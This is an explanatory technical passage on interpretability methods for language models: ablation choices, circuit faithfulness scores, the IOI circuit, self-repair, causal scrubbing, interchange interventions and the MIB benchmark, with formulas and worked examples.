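Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. In the IOI test, the reference sentences used the same templates with three different names, so the averages can keep the information that a name comes next while removing which name it is. This lets a researcher study one narrow task while leaving the model's general grammar processing intact.

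Resample ablation replaces an activation with one that the model actually produces on another input. This deletes what differs between the two inputs and keeps what they share. One drawback is that it can miss parts of the mechanism. If an activation matters for the task but is the same on both prompts in each pair, swapping it within the pair changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validated its circuits with mean ablation for this reason.

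The other drawback is that the donor input adds its own information. Miller and colleagues saw this in a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When they used resample ablation instead, accuracy was 0%, because the donor athlete always played a different sport and the model output that sport.

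Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect "spoofing" and separate it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation should measure. A spoofed model treats the input as a different one, or receives contradictory signals and produces incoherent activations. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation of a component A with the constant that does the least damage:

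a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(X; A = a), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the full model's output on input X, and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from it. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be less than the damage done by the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore spoofing.

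For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling from a random IOI sentence. Most of the damage these three standard methods measured for a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation caused 88.9% as much damage as resampling from a matched sentence with different names, so this kind of resampling is nearly as good for single components when the task allows matched sentences.

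The gap is larger for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges left intact, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than under matched resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a procedure that starts from the mean, adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. But because the constants are fitted to the task, they can supply anything that is the same in every example, such as the fact that a name should come next. They may also fall outside the range of activations that the model naturally produces.

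### Scoring the result

For the IOI circuit, the usual score is the logit difference recovered. It compares the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one when only the circuit is intact (F) with the same preference in the full model (M):

recovered = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

At 100%, the circuit's preference for the correct name is as strong as the full model's, and below 0% its preference is for the wrong name. A score of 150% is no better than 50%, since both are 50 percentage points from 100%.

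With more than one prompt, the result depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the ratio of the means is 100%, even though the circuit matched the model on neither prompt. The circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, so the mean of the ratios is 187.5%. The mean of the ratios gives great weight to any prompt on which the full model was nearly undecided. With a full-model difference of 0.01, for example, a circuit difference of 1 counts as 10,000%.

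Another choice is the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness from the score m(∅) of a model in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(C) is the circuit's score and m(M) is the full model's score. On the sports task under mean ablation, a circuit that is right 33% of the time would have a faithfulness of about 0. This is fairer than giving it credit for a third of perfect accuracy, because guessing would do as well.

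### What happened to the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable ablation choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, also lowered the score. The version that best matches the original claim, which ablates edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

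Smaller details also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It was higher when the indirect object came second, as in the flower sentence, than when it came first. Franco and colleagues later found different circuits in GPT-2 small for these two orders. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing one average by another.

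Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts, and part of the 87% comes from errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues argue that other choices would have given the circuit's discoverers less confidence and might have led them to include different edges, but they do not conclude that the circuit is wrong.

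Results from 2026 show the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits for completing a Python function's documentation. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a small difference between circuits was significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation.

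Some findings hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied the attention heads a model uses to learn off-by-one addition from examples. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a version tailored to each input all reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary addition to 100%. This agreement makes the result more trustworthy than one from a single method.

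### How the ablation defines the task

Testing different ablations on a model whose mechanism is known might help show which one is right. Miller and colleagues did this with X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

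One edge runs from the input to an attention head, and the model uses it only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the output does not change and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information and makes the output wrong, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Even though the program is fully known, it therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation method.

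This had already caused confusion. An earlier comparison tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, though all three methods use or approximate resample ablation. None recovered the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under resample ablation, and had all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

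They conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation partly defines the task. In their example, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits the narrower question of how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one. Mean-ablation and zero-ablation scores for "the IOI circuit" can therefore differ and both be correct.

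### Activations the model would never produce

An ablation is supposed to show what the model does without a component. If the replacement creates an internal state that no input would produce, the result may only show how the model reacts to that unnatural state. This can happen even with resample ablation, where each replacement value comes from a real input, because the combination of values may not occur naturally. Suppose the natural pairs of values for two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

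Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single neurons will eventually push activations outside the region they naturally occupy, for nearly any shape of that region. They also measured this divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rewriting activations with an SAE, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to swap between runs. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

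This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. In other cases it produces the expected answer by a route that the model never uses. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B activation. The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The other two units in the layer output 0, so this unit alone makes the network answer A. The experimenter may then believe that the natural mechanism produced the predicted answer.

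In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers can detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

On a task about "he" and "she", distance from natural activations did not identify the false successes, which were interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Two common distance measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other interventions.

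Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range and scored how far the logit difference fell, as a fraction of a typical natural difference. For example, a fall from 3 to 1 with a typical difference of 4 gives a score of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in most cases, but not reliably.

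It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The figure was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only on one grammar task and for a version of DAS that could not use the genuine direction. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. The test also misses unnatural combinations of neuron values, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are only partly reassuring. Trained interventions such as DAS need the most caution, because training rewards any route to the expected answer.

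### Components that compensate

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three main name movers from the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, much less than expected. Eight backup name movers compensated for much of the loss, as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

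This is called self-repair. It is consistent with the sharp drops that Wang and colleagues saw when they replaced only the edge from each of these heads to the output, because later heads never received that change. This kind of edge ablation measures a head's direct contribution, whereas node ablation measures how well the model performs without the head.

Self-repair occurs in more than one circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw one layer compensate for the loss of another when a language model recalled facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families, especially among heads in later layers, though the repair was imperfect.

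The repair happens partly because some components always push against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair after removing the name movers to the two negative name movers, which suppress the answer less when the name movers no longer promote it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this holds more generally. They asked four models whether statements were true, pairing each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Any replacement value v for such a neuron corresponds to a dose λ:

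λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is the value on the partner statement minus the value on the original. If the neuron's value is 3 on the original, true statement and 1 on its false partner, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the value from the false statement gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement, although the experimenter meant only to remove its signal. Mean ablation with an overall average of 2.5 gives 0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place. The experimenter does not choose these doses, and they differ from one pair of statements to the next.

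Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contribution E of later components depends on the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The contribution followed a nearly straight line, whereas it would have stayed flat and then risen if compensating components switched on only after damage. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, so their contribution rises as the signal fades. On this account, the component was already opposing the signal in the intact model and does not react to the ablation. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and components whose output directions can be read as words about truth, plus seven of ten IOI heads that fit the line.

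A researcher can look for backups by ablating components together. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the eight known IOI backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed. On other mechanisms, the ranking usually had a positive but weak correlation with measured repair, averaging 0.12 (rank correlation).

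Compensation is an example of an interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the state of another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that ordinary patching results mix such interactions with the patched component's own effect, and that the interactions scale with the distance between the original and replacement activations. This is another reason to avoid extreme replacement values.

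Patching one component at a time generally cannot measure the interaction. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use four runs instead:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Y is the logit difference, u and v are replacement outputs for an earlier and a later head, and 0 means that the experimenter holds a head at its original output. If the logit difference is 3 normally, 2.5 with either head replaced and 2 with both replaced, then T = 0 and the effects add up. If it is instead 1 with both replaced, T = −1.

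For the S-inhibition heads and name movers in the IOI circuit, T was typically 2.62% of the name mover's own effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small values, but a planned comparison with other heads was inconclusive. Because the experimenters fixed the name mover's output in all four runs, the result doesn't cover the main way S-inhibition heads are supposed to act, which is by changing where the name movers attend.

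### What to report

Miller and colleagues ask for a precise description of the procedure and for results in the average and the worst case. Kadu and colleagues add a checklist for patching experiments. Together with the hazards above, this means that a report of an ablation should state:

- the claim under test, including the inputs it covers and whether constant information, such as token positions, counts as part of the task;
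- all six choices, for example "attention heads in GPT-2 small, whole outputs, mean ablation at specific positions, clean input, everything outside the circuit";
- where the replacement values came from, including the reference or donor inputs, their number and how the researcher matched them;
- the formula for the score, the order of averaging and the score of the fully ablated model;
- the spread across prompts as well as the average;
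- the result under at least one other replacement value;
- how far the altered activations are from natural ones, and whether the effect survives when later neurons stay within their natural ranges;
- whether later components could respond to the ablation, and, before calling a component unimportant, what happened when the researcher ablated it together with possible backups;
- which of these decisions the researcher made before seeing the results.

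## Testing a whole circuit or algorithm

The IOI explanation claims that 26 heads, and no others, move the names around, and that they do so by a three-step algorithm. A single ablation cannot test all of this. Researchers test the choice of heads by comparing the circuit with the full model under many different ablations. They test the algorithm by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the model still behaves as the algorithm would.

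### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In 2022, Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the same average for the full model M. C∖K is the circuit without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
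- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike when an experimenter removes the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- **Minimality:** every component v makes a difference in some situation. For each v there is a set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness alone is too weak a test because it can't detect a missing backup. Suppose a model relies on head A, and head B takes over completely if A fails. The logit difference is 3 in the full model, still 3 without A, and 0 without both. A circuit that contains only A also gives 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But someone who used this circuit to predict the effect of removing A would expect a logit difference of 0 and observe 3. The completeness test detects this error because removing K = {A} from both the circuit and the model leaves a gap of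 |0 − 3| = 3. Adding B to the circuit reduces the gap to 0.

The minimality criterion also needs the set K because of the backup. Removing either A or B alone from the circuit {A, B} doesn't change the score, so a test that removed one head at a time would discard both. If the experimenter removes A first, removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0, which shows that B belongs in the circuit.

The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, hence the figure of 87%. Completeness is much harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built subsets one component at a time, choosing each to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit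 difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but it is unclear what is missing, because these subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning. On minimality, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference for some K, though this is a low bar of about 0.04.

Faithfulness alone can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues left the backup and negative name movers out of the circuit, the faithfulness gap shrank to 0.1, which would make the simpler circuit the better explanation by that measure. But removing random subsets or whole classes of components showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full model recovered from removals that the circuit did not. The targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so the larger circuit is better only on the easier tests.

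### Statistical tests of a circuit

These criteria do not specify how small a gap has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with a definite result. They define a circuit as a set of edges and score both the circuit and the model on every input, using a measure such as the logit difference.

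The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time:

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

The circuit fails if there is strong evidence that the proportion is below 40% or above 60%. The size of the differences doesn't affect the result, so a circuit that is 3 too high on half the inputs and 3 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.01 too low would fail.

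In the independence test, the experimenter removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit performed the whole task, the remainder's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues check this by measuring the dependence between the two sets of scores and comparing it with the dependence after shuffling one set. If the dependence is clearly stronger before shuffling, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.

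The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing an edge e from a circuit C changes its score s by an average of:

δ(e, C) = E|s(C) − s(C without e)|

Removing even a useless edge usually changes the score slightly, so the researchers compare the circuit's edges with random ones. They add a random path to the circuit, which they assume is irrelevant, then remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is strong evidence that its effect does not exceed those of 90% of the random edges. The circuit fails if even one of its edges is unnecessary, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

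Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from transformers whose weights a compiler produced from a program, so the correct circuit is known. One of these does the same task as X-Proportion, and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers had found the remaining four circuits in trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
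| Proportion (compiled) | Calculate the proportion of "x" so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Name the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
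| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from toy transformers, while the IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a problem, and a small dataset can miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

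The IOI circuit's failure on minimality does not contradict Wang and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time while the rest of the circuit is intact, and so would count the edges of a perfect backup as unnecessary. This kind of redundancy may partly explain why they could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. For the greater-than circuit, they could remove about 50%. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as they removed more edges, as expected when some heads, such as the negative name movers, work against the correct answer.

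A circuit can fail a strict test and still have value, so Shi and colleagues also compared each of the four with 100 random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a given size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%.

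Tests that removed the circuit gave less clear results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it, but this did not hold for the docstring circuit when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from a corrupted input but not under zero ablation, so it partly reflects the choice of ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

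### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests depends on what the parts of a circuit compute. If Wang and colleagues had exchanged the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head", the circuit would have received exactly the same scores. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, extends the test to these functions. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing swaps all of them at once:

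1. Write the explanation as a graph. Each node is a simple calculation and corresponds to a part of the model.
2. Choose a random reference input and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that the explanation includes, choose another random input on which the corresponding node has the same value, and use the part's activation from there. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with a new input each time.
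4. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use activations from any random input. All the irrelevant parts that feed into the same node share one input.
5. Measure the loss, which is high when the output is far from the reference input's correct answer. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

For example, a network might receive three numbers and decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Under a proposed explanation, part A would check the first number, part B would check the second, and part D would output "yes" if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number would not affect the output.

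If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), the answer is "yes". The experimenter draws another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), on which A's check succeeds and B's fails. A's activation can therefore come from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2), and B's from any input whose second number is at most 3, such as (1, 2, 9). C's activation can come from any input. The second and third numbers fed to A can come from yet another input, since A should not depend on them. If the explanation is right, the network still answers "yes", although its parts have processed unrelated inputs. If A also uses the third number, the swaps will cause mistakes and the loss will rise.

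The score is the share of the loss recovered:

recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

The baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers randomly among the inputs. Suppose the model's loss is 0.2, the baseline is 1.0 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.4. The explanation recovers (1.0 − 0.4)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 75%.

Redwood Research first tested an explanation of a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The first of its three claims was that three heads deliver the important information to the output, with two checking that the sequence opens correctly and has equal numbers of both parentheses, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The other two claims described how these heads obtain their information. The claim about the heads recovered 88% when combined with one of these claims and 84%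 when combined with the other, but all three together recovered only 72%. The figure fell because each added claim allows more swaps, and the test of the full explanation combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

An explanation that treats the whole network as a single node depending on the entire input allows no real swaps, so it recovers 100% without explaining anything. Scores are therefore comparable only between equally specific explanations.

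The method also exposed gaps in a well-known explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. According to this explanation, an induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. For a two-layer model, the explanation recovered 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers revised it to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the current position reach the head, and include three earlier heads that attend to repeated tokens.

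A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is true. Causal scrubbing can't reject several kinds of false or incomplete explanation:

- If two features always occur together in the dataset, they allow the same swaps. A detector of full stops and a detector of sentence endings are indistinguishable if every sentence in the data ends in a full stop.
- The method tests only which inputs a part treats as equivalent. A part that signals "greater than 3" and one that signals "not greater than 3" divide the inputs in the same way.
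- Omissions can cancel out. Suppose that the right answer gets 4 points from a known mechanism, 1 from an undiscovered one, and −1 from a head that suppresses it. An explanation that misses both the undiscovered mechanism and the suppressing head still accounts for the total of 4.
- Drawing two correlated error terms from different inputs can make the model look better than it is. If each has a variance of 1 and they are always equal, their sum has a variance of 4. After independent draws, it has a variance of only 2.

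Some true explanations are also hard to test. The method requires exact matches, which may not exist if an explanation concerns a continuous quantity. A rare combination of properties may occur in only one text, leaving no other text to swap in. The algorithm can also become very slow, because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output.

To catch false explanations, Redwood Research proposed having an adversary add details to an explanation and look for those that change its score the most. A large change means the original explanation left out something important. The team had not solved all the problems with this idea, and it became less confident in the method. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thinks the method was mainly useful for showing that explanations researchers had found convincing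 were incomplete, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

### Interchange interventions

The swaps in causal scrubbing should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer in a specific way, so they test a more precise prediction. Redwood Research considered tests meant to change behaviour, but worried that these tests could push the model into unnatural states, where even a correct explanation might fail.

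An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might use a variable for the carry. For 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so the algorithm writes 2 and carries 1. The tens then add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 13 + 21, the carry is 0 and the answer is 34. If the carry in the first sum is set to its value from the second, the tens add up to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the answer becomes 32.

Suppose a researcher thinks a certain activation in a language model represents the carry. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but inserts this activation from a run on 13 + 21, which has no carry. If the model answers 32, it has behaved like the algorithm. If it still answers 42, the inserted activation did not affect the answer. If it answers 34, the activation probably contains the whole answer and not just the carry.

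Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. For N pairs of a base input b and a donor input c:

accuracy = (1/N) × number of pairs for which M(b; h from c) = A(b; X from c)

M is the model, h is the activation, A is the algorithm and X is its variable. If 65 of 100 pairs match, the accuracy is 65%. The accuracy also depends on which pairs are chosen. If the donor were 18 + 34, which also has a carry of 1, the predicted answer would still be 42. An activation that plays no part in addition would then pass, and it would score 50% if half the pairs had equal carries. A useful test therefore needs many pairs on which the swap should change the answer.

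Researchers first used this approach to study how models handle logical relations between sentences. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, they had to guess which part of the network corresponded to which variable, and a wrong guess could make them miss a real structure.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces the guess with training. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so DAS looks for a direction in the space of activations. For a direction u of length 1, the swap is:

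h_new = h_b + (uᵀh_c − uᵀh_b)u

Suppose two neurons represent a value by their sum. Their activations are (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the donor, so the swap should change the sum from 4 to 2. Swapping only the first neuron gives (0, 1), with a sum of 1, and swapping only the second gives (3, 2), with a sum of 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (2, 0), which has the correct sum of 2 and keeps the difference between the neurons at 2, as it was on the base input.

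The researcher does not know the right direction in advance, so DAS starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent until the swaps produce the algorithm's predicted answers as often as possible. It can also learn several directions at once. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. High accuracy does not show that only this algorithm fits, since incompatible algorithms can align with the same model.

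### Comparing methods with MIB

Researchers had usually tested their methods on tasks and metrics they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was an improvement. *MIB*, released in April 2025, provides common tasks, fixed pairs of original and counterfactual inputs, and a private test set. It has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance for a task. In causal variable localization, a method finds the part of an activation that represents a variable, such as the carry when adding numbers.

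Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The variable track adds RAVEL, a task about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model that the team trained to use a known circuit for IOI. Each model is used only for tasks it can do. GPT-2 small, for example, can do only IOI.

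#### Circuits

Instead of a single circuit, a method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Let f(C_k) be the faithfulness, relative to the fully ablated model, of the circuit with a proportion k of the edges. MIB calculates two scores from it:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that perform the task more strongly. CMD (circuit-model distance) is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, and 0 is the best possible score. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.6 at every size, its CPR would be 0.6 and its CMD 0.4. If the faithfulness were 1.4 at every size, the CPR would be 1.4, but the CMD would still be 0.4. CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining what the model does because it also accounts for components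 that hurt performance.

Small circuits have very little influence on either score because the formulas give every percentage point of edges equal weight. Even if all circuits with up to 1% of the edges failed completely, the CMD would rise by only about 0.01. A very low CMD therefore shows mainly that a method's large circuits match the model, and those are the hardest for a person to understand.

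In the original comparison, attribution and mask optimization methods did best. Mask optimization uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP), an attribution method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge, which is much faster than patching them one by one. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several points between the original and the counterfactual input.

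*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the private test set. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while EAP and EAP-IG both reached 0.03. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task, but its CMD was better on four, equal on four and worse on three. EAP-IG therefore reliably finds circuits that perform the task more strongly, but it does not reliably find circuits that are closer to the model.

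Researchers can check a method more directly on the model with a known circuit, by seeing whether it ranks the true edges above the others. On this check, the version of EAP-IG in these comparisons had an AUROC of 0.71, while EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 despite a much worse CMD of 0.29 for IOI in GPT-2 small. This is a reason not to treat CMD as a measure of correctness, although the AUROC and CMD scores come from different models and so don't prove that a faithful circuit can have the wrong edges.

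Arad and colleagues also describe a competition on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team improved the choice of edges by recalculating the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropping edges that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. Its CMD scores were especially low, including 0.01 for IOI in Llama, but it scored 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice task, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and achieved the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. The teams also skipped many combinations of model and task, and nobody measured the computing time.

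A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits do the task well but don't match the model's behavior closely. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components, with another method, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored above the full model. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

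These circuits usually consist of whole attention heads and MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes such circuits as much coarser than circuits made of neurons. MIB's circuit track also scores only how well a method locates a mechanism. According to Khan and colleagues, similar benchmarks also score only location, and researchers have rarely benchmarked explanations of what the components do.

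#### Variables

The variable track comes closer to testing such an account, because its score is interchange intervention accuracy. Arad and colleagues list the original results and those of the only team that competed in this track. The table shows the accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the experimenter swaps | Country of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer |
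|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Selected SAE latents | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Directions from DAS | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 70 (79) | 53 (65) | no result |
| DAS with an added MLP | 70 (78) | no result | 81 (94) |

Among the original methods, DAS did best overall, and SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons. However, DAS has the advantage of training on the same interventions that the test uses, and SAEs may still be useful for other purposes. For the carry in Gemma-2 2B, DAS did worse, reaching 35% in its best layer, compared with 43% for selected neurons and 44% for selected latents. These low scores are hard to interpret because Gemma may represent the carry in a form that none of these methods can isolate, or it may add numbers without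 a separate carry.

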